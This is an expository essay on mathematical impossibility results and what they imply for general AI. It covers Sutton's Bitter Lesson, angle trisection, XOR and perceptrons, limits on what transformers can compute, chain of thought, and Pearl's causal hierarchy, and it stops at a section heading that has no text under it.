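# Problems that no search or learning method can solve, and what they mean for general AI

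## What is claimed for general search and learning methods

An impossibility result is a proof that no method of a stated kind can solve a stated problem from stated inputs. Mathematicians have produced such proofs since antiquity, first in geometry and later in algebra, logic and the theory of computation. Many of them apply to artificial intelligence (AI) and bear on the long-running question of whether two very general techniques, search and learning, could lead to general AI with enough computing power and data. General AI here means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

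Searching means going through candidate answers and keeping the best one, as a chess program does when it plays out possible continuations before it moves. Learning here means using data to choose the answer. A learning procedure, or learner, is any rule that turns data into predictions, a model or a choice of action. A method's search space is the set of candidates it can choose from.

### Sutton's essay

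The best-known case for search and learning is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. Sutton reviews seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform the alternatives by a large margin. He attributes this to the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers, he argues, work as if their machines would never get faster, and on a fixed machine, building in human knowledge of the subject is one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical research project lasts, far more computation becomes available, and programs that can use it overtake those that rely on expert knowledge.

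He gives four examples. In chess, the methods that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also played against themselves to learn a value function, an estimate of how good a position is. In speech recognition, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Entrants using hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of an unseen sequence of states and require much more computation, beat those who drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers once looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Neural networks replaced these methods and keep only a few built-in notions, such as convolution, the use of one small filter at every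 position in the image.

Sutton concludes from these cases that building in knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from the rival approach of scaling up search and learning. He argues that the contents of minds are too complex to write down by hand, so researchers should build in only the methods that let the machine discover them itself.

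### What the essay does and does not claim

*The Bitter Lesson* generalises from history. Each of its examples compares two approaches to a problem that people already handled well, such as playing chess or understanding speech. The essay therefore ranks methods, and one method can rank above another even on a problem that neither solves. Its list of examples would also have left out any field in which search and learning made no progress. The essay neither proves nor argues that enough computation will solve every problem.

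In a September 2025 interview (*Richard Sutton*), Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether the bitter lesson would still hold once general AI arrives. Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next seventy years. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of whether large general models can replace specialised ones, also classes his argument as historical, and describes the debate around it as mostly assertion and isolated demonstrations.

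The essay is also more careful than its reputation suggests. Sutton writes that search and learning "seem" to scale without limit and that they find good approximations, which leaves open whether they can find exact or guaranteed answers. He grants that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, though he thinks that in practice they do. In a later podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he repeats that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that AI still needs sophisticated algorithms, provided they scale. Even the methods in his vision example still use convolution, which is an inductive bias, meaning something that makes a learner prefer some answers to others that fit the data equally well. How much inductive bias a learner needs is a separate dispute.

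Many readers took a stronger claim from Sutton's essay. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes how the slogan "Scale Is All You Need" grew out of the essay, and argues that scale is necessary but insufficient. Sutton lent the slogan some support by writing that only the use of computation matters in the long run. That is defensible as advice to a researcher choosing how to spend ten years, but it is false as a law about all problems, since a single impossibility proof is enough to refute it.

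Sutton also does not believe that every system that uses large amounts of computation is on the way to general AI. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn from enormous quantities of human text. He told Sequoia Capital that they are both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they scaled enormously but the finite supply of human text will hold them back. The Tech (2026), a newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported his view, from a lecture there in May, that large-scale pretraining on such text is a "dead end" for superintelligence. Many people in the field dispute this forecast.

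### Pearl's "theoretical impediments"

Fourteen months before Sutton's essay, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, made a claim of a different type. A theoretical impediment is a limit that more data, more computation or a better objective (the quantity that training tries to improve) cannot remove. Pearl's example, which rests on a three-level scheme now called the ladder of causation, is a learner that only watches the world: from observation alone it cannot work out what would happen if someone stepped in and changed something, "regardless of how big the data". He concludes that human-level AI cannot come solely from learners that lack a model of how the world works. This conclusion reaches further than the limit itself, because it also depends on what machines people build and what they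 let those machines do. Still, one can accept Pearl's limit and Sutton's history together. Sutton compares methods on problems that some method can solve, while Pearl picks out questions whose answers the inputs do not contain. A roomful of experts with the same observations and no further assumptions would be just as stuck as a neural network, so the limit is no victory for hand-written programs, unless the knowledge that experts write into them counts as an extra input. (It often should.)

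### How to read an impossibility result

In everyday speech, "impossible" has several meanings. Quanta Magazine (2020) distinguishes the improbable, such as two identical shuffled decks of cards, from the impractical, such as copying out the Library of Congress by hand, and the physically impossible, such as a perpetual-motion machine. Mathematical impossibility is stricter than all of these. It is proved from explicit assumptions, and no amount of time or skill can overcome it unless one of those assumptions fails to hold. This may be part of why students and amateur mathematicians find such theorems notoriously hard to understand, a difficulty Lützen (2011) notes in *Mathematical Impossibility in History and in the Classroom*.

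Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists. Lützen (2009) recounts in *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?* that Wantzel's contemporaries hardly noticed the proof.

In modern terms the proof goes like this. Starting from a segment of length 1, compass and straightedge can produce only those lengths that one can reach by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. To trisect an angle of 60° one would have to construct the length cos 20°. The identity cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ, with θ = 20° and x = cos 20°, gives

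8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0.

No fraction solves this equation. When no fraction solves a cubic equation with whole-number coefficients, repeated square roots cannot produce a solution either. The two instruments therefore cannot construct the length cos 20°, so they cannot trisect a 60° angle.

Four questions bring out what such a theorem means, for a geometer or for a learner:

1. What does the learner seek? Here it is an exact third of any angle whatever. A method that works for some angles would not count.
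2. What does the learner have to work with? The geometer has the angle, the two instruments and a finite number of steps. For a machine, the list would include its data, any assumptions its designers supply, and whether it may run experiments or ask questions.
3. What does the proof establish, and about which learners? Wantzel's covers every sequence of permitted steps, including the ones nobody has thought of. Other proofs cover less, for instance only learners that finish in a reasonable time, and some of them lean on a conjecture that nobody has proved.
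4. Which premise could one change?

The fourth question usually has several answers, as trisection shows. One can change the instruments. The University of Pittsburgh's course pages, *HPS 0628 Paradox*, explain that the classical constructions become possible with other curves and devices, and even two marks on the straightedge are enough for trisection. One can also restrict the problem to certain angles, such as 90°, which is easy to trisect. Or one can give up exactness. Compass and straightedge can halve any angle repeatedly, which gives a quarter of it, a sixteenth and so on, and 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … adds up to 1/3. Ten terms of that sum come within about one three-millionth of the original angle, which is closer than anyone can draw, so the impossibility theorem doesn't limit a carpenter in practice.

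### Four kinds of obstacle

Problems resist solution for different reasons, and each reason calls for its own remedy.

Some problems have no answer. For example, no fraction equals the square root of 2. Lützen's *A History of Mathematical Impossibility* opens with the geometrical form of this discovery. A program that tries fractions one after another will find closer and closer approximations for as long as it runs, but it will never find an exact answer.

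In other cases an answer exists but the data do not determine it. Suppose that two numbers add up to 10 and the task is to find the first. Measuring the sum a million times does not help, because 3 and 7 fit as well as 4 and 6. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely, so the first number is not identifiable. Adding a different kind of measurement, such as the difference between the two numbers, would make it identifiable.

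A third obstacle is time. A panel of 100 on-off switches has 2¹⁰⁰ settings, and a machine that tests a billion settings a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. A problem is intractable when every method of solving it takes time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. A large search space alone doesn't show that a problem is intractable, because there is usually a faster method than trying every possibility. The falling cost of computation that Sutton describes helps only slightly with intractable problems. If the work doubles with each extra switch, a machine twice as fast can handle only one more switch in the same time.

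Finally, a problem may be uncomputable, which means that no program can solve it, however much time and memory the program has. Alan Turing gave the standard example in the 1930s when he showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. This is true even though the program and its input fix the answer in each case.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys more than forty such results and sorts them by mechanism into deduction, indistinguishability, induction, tradeoffs and intractability. Most of these categories correspond to the obstacles above. Deduction covers uncomputable problems and truths that a formal system cannot prove. Tradeoffs are cases where no answer exists because no option is best on every criterion. Indistinguishability and induction both cover cases where the data do not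 determine the answer. In the first, different realities produce the same data, so even unlimited data would not separate them. Unlimited data would settle an induction problem, but any finite amount leaves many possible answers. The survey also separates results about formal mathematical models from results about systems that learn from observation.

The survey also marks which entries have a proof. It lists none for Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Yampolskiy's argument that people cannot safely control a superior intelligence is marked as proved only "under degenerate conditions". The proof concerns explicit control, in which a system carries out orders literally, and the survey points out that the same reasoning would show that a person cannot control himself. That consequence is a reason to re-examine the premises before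 basing policy on the theorem. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that deductive results rule out 100 per cent safety guarantees, but that probabilistic guarantees remain attainable.

### Worst case and typical case

Many impossibility results concern the worst case, which is the hardest instance the problem allows. One bad instance is enough to show that a method does not solve every instance, and that instance may never arise in practice. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) likens worst-case analysis to Murphy's Law, as if an opponent who knew the algorithm had picked the input to make it perform badly.

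Worst-case analysis can be badly misleading about which method is faster in practice. Linear programming maximises a total subject to linear constraints, as when a factory divides scarce materials among its products. The simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the region of permitted solutions, is fast in practice, although contrived inputs can force standard versions of it to take an exponential number of steps. The ellipsoid method is guaranteed to run in polynomial time but is usually slower.

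*Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* offers an explanation of why the simplex method is usually fast even though some inputs make it very slow. An opponent chooses the constraints, Ā and ȳ, and small random errors, G and h, then disturb them. The simplex method must maximise zᵀx subject to (Ā + G)x ≤ ȳ + h. The measure of difficulty is the running time averaged over the errors, for the opponent's most damaging choice. If the errors are zero, this is the ordinary worst case, and if they are large enough to swamp the opponent's choice, it becomes an average over random inputs. For small errors, the simplex method takes polynomial time on average, so a slight random change to a very slow input is normally enough to make it manageable.

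Not every worst-case theorem can be dismissed on these grounds. A claim about typical cases depends on an assumption about which inputs are typical, and some problems appear to be hard on nearly every randomly chosen instance. Modern cryptography relies on such problems. Worst cases also matter when a system has an attacker, who will look for the rare input that makes it fail. Brcic and Yampolskiy treat safety as a game against an ideal adversary for this reason.

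## Parallel lines, XOR and other searches for what does not exist

### Two lines that never meet

Suppose a program has to find the point where the lines y = x and y = x + 1 cross. It could pick a value of x, measure the vertical gap between the lines, and move in whichever direction makes the gap smaller. Neural networks are trained in much the same way. The training program computes a gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as each adjustable number changes, and then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. For these two lines the gap is (x + 1) − x = 1 at every x, so the gradient is zero everywhere. It gives the program no direction to move in, and no number of steps will shrink the gap.

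One step of algebra shows that the lines never cross. A crossing point would have to satisfy both equations, but subtracting one from the other leaves 0 = 1. This rules out every x, including the values that no program would ever get to.

Tilting the upper line slightly, to y = 1.001x + 1, changes the gap to 1 + 0.001x, so the lines cross at x = −1000. A program that tries every whole number from −100 to 100 finds no crossing for either pair of lines. A more careful program would detect that the tilted line's gap shrinks from 1.1 at x = 100 to 0.9 at x = −100, and would use that slope to find the crossing. But if it measures gaps to six decimal places, it will miss a tilt of one part in a trillion and wrongly classify lines that cross at x = −1,000,000,000,000 as parallel. Every search with a limited range and limited precision will miss some crossings in this way. Subtracting one line's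 equation from the other's avoids the problem. If the upper line is y = (1 + a)x + 1, a crossing point must satisfy ax = −1, which has a solution for every a except exactly zero.

The proof depends on what counts as a point. Projective geometry, which grew out of the study of perspective, adds a "point at infinity" to the plane for every direction. It describes a point by three numbers (X : Y : Z), with x = X/Z and y = Y/Z, and treats triples that differ only by a common factor as the same point. The line y = x becomes Y = X, and y = x + 1 becomes Y = X + Z. Subtracting now gives Z = 0 instead of 0 = 1, and the point (1 : 1 : 0) lies on both lines. This point has no ordinary coordinates, because calculating them would mean dividing by zero, but it corresponds to the spot on the horizon where straight railway tracks seem to join. The problem is still impossible as stated, so the projective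 answer is useful for drawing a vanishing point but not for finding a crossing with an x and a y.

### XOR and the single threshold unit

Training a neural network means searching for values of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, that eliminate its errors. For some networks and tasks, no such values exist. The usual example is from *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book analysing the early learning machines of that name, which Frank Rosenblatt had developed in the late 1950s.

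The simplest such machine is a single linear threshold unit. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. The task is to compute XOR, or "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. A unit with weights w₁ and w₂ must meet four conditions, one for each possible input.

- For (0, 0) the output must be 0, so b ≤ 0.
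- For (1, 0) the output must be 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
- For (0, 1) the output must be 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
- For (1, 1) the output must be 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the conditions for (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the conditions for (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No numbers satisfy both, so no setting of the weights computes XOR. Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and the unit can only divide them with one straight line. No straight line separates two opposite corners from the other two.

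A training program will search for weights that compute XOR even though none exist. If it fits the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b to the four correct answers by least squares, the best fit has both weights at zero and b at one half, so the model outputs one half for every input. The gradient there is zero, much as with the parallel lines, and no adjustment can reduce the remaining error. A threshold unit can get three of the four cases right (weights of 1 and b = −0.5 fail only on (1, 1)), but neither more data nor more computation will let it get all four. This is a very small example of the type of theoretical impediment that Pearl described.

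Adding a hidden layer, a set of units between the inputs and the output, solves this. Let h₁ output 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0, that is, when at least one input is 1. Let h₂ output 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0, that is, when both inputs are 1. The output unit gives 1 when h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 > 0.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
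| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A single unit can also compute XOR if it gets the product x₁x₂ as a third input, since x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals XOR. But then somebody has to think of the product. The hidden layer is the fix that fits Sutton's advice, because it enlarges the space that training searches without building in anything about XOR.

### What the theorem did to neural networks

Minsky and Papert also analyzed inputs of more than two bits. They let a threshold unit combine the outputs of many detectors, each taking at most k of the inputs, and asked how large k must be for a given task. For parity, which is XOR extended to n bits (is the number of 1s odd?), at least one detector must receive all n. In slides for a seminar at the Collège de France, Bottou (2023) describes this "order-k perceptron" as a metaphor for parallel computation and points out that it also covers a much newer design than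 Rosenblatt's, the convolutional network with a final pooling layer.

Popular histories often blame *Perceptrons* for the decline of neural-network research in the 1970s. The XOR proof would have been a poor reason for that decline, because it concerns only a single unit. Researchers had known since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's work in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function. Minsky and Papert knew this too. They suspected that work on several layers would be sterile, but they presented this as a judgement, not a theorem.

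Researchers lacked a good way to train hidden units. A threshold unit's output stays constant under small changes to its weights and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient search therefore gets stuck, as it did with the parallel lines, although here a solution exists. Smooth units remove the flat stretches, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which computes the gradient through any number of layers.

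Bottou gives a more mundane reason why perceptrons lost ground. Programmable digital computers were already useful for tasks such as scientific calculation and accounting, while the machines of the day were too slow to make perceptrons useful. The book may still have discouraged people who would otherwise have waited for faster hardware, and the two causes are hard to separate.

### Transformers that answer at once

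The transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, has many layers and can compute XOR. But its depth is limited, and this has led to a new set of impossibility proofs.

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each position in the sequence. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every list with a weighted average of information from across the sequence. In most current language models, attention uses only the current position and earlier ones. After the last layer, the network produces one new token. The number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the text, so a longer text requires more parallel computation but no more sequential steps.

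*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a limit on how well a single attention layer can combine two facts when both are in the prompt. The prompt lists each person's mother and each mother's profession, then ends with a question such as "What is the profession of John's mother?" Suppose there are n people and n mothers, and the layer has H attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel), each of which outputs d numbers of p bits. If H(d + 1)p is less than n log₂ n, the layer must get some of these questions wrong.

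The proof replaces the layer with three people. Grace knows everyone's mother, Faye knows every mother's profession, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other. Grace can tell him who John's mother is. Faye doesn't know which mother matters, so she has to send her whole list. There are nⁿ possible lists, and it takes n log₂ n bits to say which one is hers. If she sends fewer, two different lists will produce the same message, and Xavier won't be able to answer when John's mother is someone whose profession differs between the lists.

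An attention layer can do no better than these three. The weighted average at the position of the question is one sum divided by another, and each sum splits into a part from Grace's sentences, a part from Faye's and a part from Xavier's. For each of the H heads, Faye's sentences contribute d numbers to the numerator and one to the denominator. At p bits per number, that is H(d + 1)p bits in total. With 16 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the total is 16,640 bits, and the theorem applies once the lists have more than about 1,570 entries. For lists of 4,096 entries, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 22 per cent on randomly chosen lists.

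Those sizes are realistic, but transformers in practical use have more than one layer. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't hold for several layers. A second layer amounts to a second round of messages, in which Xavier can ask Faye about the right person.

For deeper networks, researchers compare transformers with circuits built from logic gates. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from earlier proofs that a transformer which answers immediately can compute only functions in the class TC⁰. A function is in TC⁰ if circuits can compute it with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026),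 in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that each layer of the transformer can be translated into a small block of gates, with majority gates to do the averaging, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. The translation assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to keep track of positions.

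Several ordinary tasks seem to lie outside TC⁰, including following the states of an arbitrary finite-state machine (a device with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input once, symbol by symbol), finding out whether a network of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another, and solving systems of linear equations. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of all problems that a program can decide in polynomial time, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open. If the two classes were equal, these limits would disappear. Few complexity theorists expect that, but the limits are still conditional, unlike the one in the XOR proof.

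*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit without relying on the conjecture. It considers a chain of L functions, each of which takes the result of the one before, and proves that a transformer with L layers cannot compute the chain for a prompt of length n if Hdp ≤ n^(1/2⁴ᴸ). The proof requires that each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The paper also shows that a comparable result without this restriction would be a breakthrough in the theory of circuits, where people have sought such proofs for decades without success.

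The theorem applies only to prompts far longer than any real one. For the heads in the example above, Hdp is 16,384, or 2¹⁴. With two layers, the condition requires a prompt of at least 2³⁵⁸⁴ tokens, a number with more than a thousand digits, and each further layer raises that minimum enormously. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) likewise describes the bound as asymptotic, meaning that it concerns inputs that grow without limit. The theorem therefore cannot explain any mistake that a chatbot has actually made. It does show that an extra layer can remove a limitation at every depth, as a hidden layer does for XOR, because a transformer with L + 1 layers can compute the chain with a small number of parameters.

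The same caution applies to an older result about parity. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers of a certain kind cannot compute parity, but Peng and colleagues note that this limit, too, appears to apply only to unrealistically large inputs. They add that other researchers have since presented transformers that compute parity reliably for all practical purposes.

### Writing out the steps

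A transformer can get more depth without more layers by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass through the network, so each pass can build on the result of the last. To find the parity of a thousand bits, the model can go through them one at a time and write down the parity of the bits so far, which takes only one XOR per step.

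How much this helps depends on how many tokens the model writes. The first four rows below draw on Merrill and Sabharwal and on the tighter bound for logarithmic chains in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. The last row also comes from that survey.

| Tokens written, for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only functions in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only functions in TC⁰ |
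| About n | Any finite-state machine, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything that a computer program can compute |

The results in the lower rows depend on a construction in which the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine moves a read-write head along a tape, one cell at a time. The transformer has no tape, so for every step it writes a token recording the machine's new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, it adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, then looks up the symbol written the last time the head was there. Attention can do both the addition and the lookup.

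Merrill and Sabharwal's version assumes idealised attention and a slightly altered way of rescaling numbers inside the network. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that standard attention is enough if the number of tokens is unlimited.

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Written steps can also affect whether it does, because they can serve as a training signal. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that gaining the extra depth by running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes would often be intractable in practice. And no program can solve some problems, even with unlimited written steps.

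Short chains are also provably not enough for some tasks. Peng and colleagues show that a single layer that must apply a function repeatedly needs a number of written steps that grows at least in proportion to √(n/Hdp). *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a task, called chain identification, that one layer can solve by writing out steps but that no transformer of fixed depth can solve in a constant number of steps. This again depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ does not contain all of NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) gives a more general result: even a small increase in the permitted number of steps enlarges the set of problems that transformers can solve, so no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them.

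Most of these papers concern what some transformer could do with the right weights, but *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines what a trained model can still do without its chain of thought. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. If the chain is replaced with filler tokens or a restatement of the question, the model has only a fixed number of passes, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. This holds however the model was trained, and whether or not the chain accurately describes its reasoning.

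They tested this by giving models a list of rearrangements of five objects and asking for their combined effect. The rearrangements came from a set of 60 known as the group A₅. According to He and colleagues, a circuit of fixed depth does no better on long lists than guessing, which is right one time in 60. For circuits with majority gates, this holds only if the conjecture about NC¹ is true. Small transformers that learned to write the running result solved lists of every tested length, from 8 to 128, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Transformers without a chain did well on short lists, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. Those with more layers could handle longer lists.

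He and colleagues then erased the chains of open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. The drop shows how much the models rely on their chains, but it doesn't show that a single pass could never solve these problems, because nobody knows how accurate a single pass could be. Some of the loss may come simply from erasing the answer, which a finished chain usually contains. Shuffling the chain's sentences did no harm, and when the researchers kept only the beginning of the chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer.

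## Predicting the effects of actions from observation alone

Writing out intermediate steps helps a transformer when the input determines the answer and the model only needs more computation to reach it, but not when the input is insufficient to determine the answer, as in Pearl's example of a learner that only observes the world.

### The ladder of causation

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which together form the ladder of causation:

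1. Association, or seeing. P(y|x) is the probability that Y = y in cases where X happens to equal x. A shop can estimate from its sales records how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to buy floss as well.
2. Intervention, or doing. P(y|do(x)) is the probability that Y = y when someone sets X to x from outside. The shop might ask what would happen to its sales if it doubled the price of toothpaste.
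3. Counterfactuals, or imagining. P(yₓ|x′, y′) is the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, in a case where X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Joe left college after two years and earns a certain salary, and he wonders what he would be earning if he had finished.

Pearl claims that answering a question on one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Sales records may not be enough to predict the effect of doubling the price, even if the shop has charged double before, because it may have done so during a shortage, when customers were unusually willing to pay. A model that can answer counterfactual questions, which are on a higher level, can predict this effect by working out what sales would be if the price were twice what it is now.

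*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the three levels using a structural causal model. The model has hidden background variables U, whose values are random, and observed variables. A function computes each observed variable from background variables and other observed variables. "Y := X" means that the function for Y copies X. To get first-level probabilities, one draws values for U, runs the functions and records the results. For an intervention do(x), one replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For a counterfactual, one keeps only the values of U that fit what actually happened, then changes X and runs the functions again with the same U.

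A simple example is a game with two dice, in which X is the sum and Y is the difference. Anyone who sees a sum of 2 knows that both dice show 1, so P(Y=0|X=2) = 1. But if a player misreports the sum as 2, the dice don't change, so P(Y=0|do(X=2)) is still 1/6.

### Two coins that always match

Suppose a learner has a long record of two variables, X and Y. Each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and they always match. At least two mechanisms would produce this record.

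- X is a fair coin, and Y := X.
- A hidden coin U is fair, X := U and Y := U.

Now someone sets X to 1. Under the first mechanism, Y copies X, so P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 1. Under the second, Y still follows the hidden coin, so P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 1/2. When no one intervenes, both mechanisms produce the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) with the same frequencies, so a longer record of observations would not help the learner tell them apart.

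The record does narrow the answer down. In half of the cases X was already 1, and Y was 1 in all of that half. Setting X to 1 changes nothing in those cases, so P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is at least 1/2. In the other half X was 0, and the record doesn't show what Y would have been if X had been 1. The true value could therefore be anything from 1/2 to 1, and the two mechanisms give the ends of that range.

Biologists face the same problem with genes. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives an invented example in which the activity of two genes correlates equally strongly with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with it. Switching off gene A would therefore reduce the trait and switching off gene B would have no effect on it, even though the measurements of the two genes look alike.

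Two variables can also be uncorrelated even though one affects the other. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment X and a recovery Y that depend on two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂. Patients take the treatment only if the coins match. Those with U₁ = 1 recover with or without treatment. The treatment would also cure those with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1, but they never take it because their coins don't match. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated, so the treatment looks useless. Giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate to three quarters.

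### A question that no experiment settles

An experiment would tell the two matching-coin mechanisms apart, but other pairs of models agree even on every experiment. Let X and U be independent fair coins, where X = 1 means that a patient received a drug and Y = 1 means that the patient recovered. Compare these two models:

- Y := U, so the drug does nothing.
- Y := X xor U, so Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1.

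If doctors give everyone the drug, half of the patients recover in either model, because U and its opposite are both fair coins. If doctors give it to no one, Y equals U in both models, and half still recover. Setting Y from outside has no effect on X in either model. Without any intervention, each of the four combinations of X and Y appears a quarter of the time in both models.

For a patient who received the drug and recovered, the two models predict different outcomes without it. In the first model, Y = 1 means that U = 1, so the patient would have recovered anyway. In the second, 1 = 1 xor U means that U = 0, so without the drug Y would have been 0 xor 0 = 0, and the patient would not have recovered. In the second model, the drug cures half of all patients and stops the other half from recovering, and the two effects cancel in every average.

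Questions like this come up in court. Pearl points out that a civil court holds a defendant responsible for an injury if it more likely than not would not have happened without the defendant's action. Bareinboim and colleagues use a similar pair of models in which a patient took a treatment and died. Without the treatment, the patient would certainly have died in one model and certainly have lived in the other. Repeating the clinical trial would not settle which model is right, because nobody can treat the same patient again under the original circumstances.

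The two models are indistinguishable only while U is unmeasured. If U were a gene that doctors could test for, a trial that reported results separately for carriers and non-carriers would distinguish them.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that nearly every causal model has rivals of the kind shown by these pairs of coins, though the pairs may look contrived. They say that level 2 collapses to level 1 for a given model if every other model that produces the same observations also gives the same answers to all questions about interventions. Level 3 collapses to level 2 if every model that agrees with the given model on all observations and interventions also agrees with it on all counterfactuals.

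The Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. It covers models with finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values, in which no variable causes itself, even indirectly. Models that agree on every counterfactual count as a single point in the space of models. The theorem says that collapse "almost always" fails to occur, meaning that a point drawn at random from this space, using any smooth distribution, has zero probability of being a model with a collapse. In the same sense, two lines in a plane almost always cross, because a line with a randomly chosen tilt has zero probability of being exactly parallel to another.

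A set of measure zero can still have members, and one of them here is the first matching-coin model, in which X is a fair coin and Y := X. Experiments on this model show that Y always takes whatever value someone gives X, which fixes the answer to every counterfactual question. Level 3 therefore collapses to level 2 for this model.

The first of the proof's two parts shows that level 2 never collapses to level 1. If some variable in the true model affects another, one can build a rival model in which a single hidden variable sets all the observed variables, with the same frequencies as in the data. Changing one observed variable in this rival has no effect on the others. If no variable in the true model affects any other, one can build a rival with an effect that never shows up in the observations, as with the patients who would benefit from a treatment they never take.

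The second part concerns levels 2 and 3, and a trial with one treatment and one outcome shows the idea. Suppose that doctors assign the treatment by tossing a coin. Every patient then belongs to one of four types:

| Type | Recovers if treated | Recovers if untreated | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | Yes | Yes | a |
| Never recovers | No | No | n |
| Helped | Yes | No | h |
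| Harmed | No | Yes | r |

The trial measures a recovery rate of a + h among treated patients and a + r among untreated ones. If a and n each decrease by a small amount ε, and h and r each increase by ε, both recovery rates stay the same, since (a − ε) + (h + ε) = a + h and (a − ε) + (r + ε) = a + r. But more patients now owe their recovery to the treatment. The two drug models above are the extreme case, with ε = 1/2. In the first, half of the patients always recover and half never do, while in the second, half are helped and half are harmed.

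One can make this shift, or its reverse, unless a or n is zero and h or r is zero as well. Four shares drawn at random meet that condition with probability zero. The full proof makes a similar small shift in any model whose variables depend on one another in some nontrivial way.

More computation doesn't help predict the effects of actions from observation alone. Bareinboim and colleagues note that their hierarchy is unrelated to those computer scientists use to rank problems by the time or memory they need.

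### What a causal graph adds

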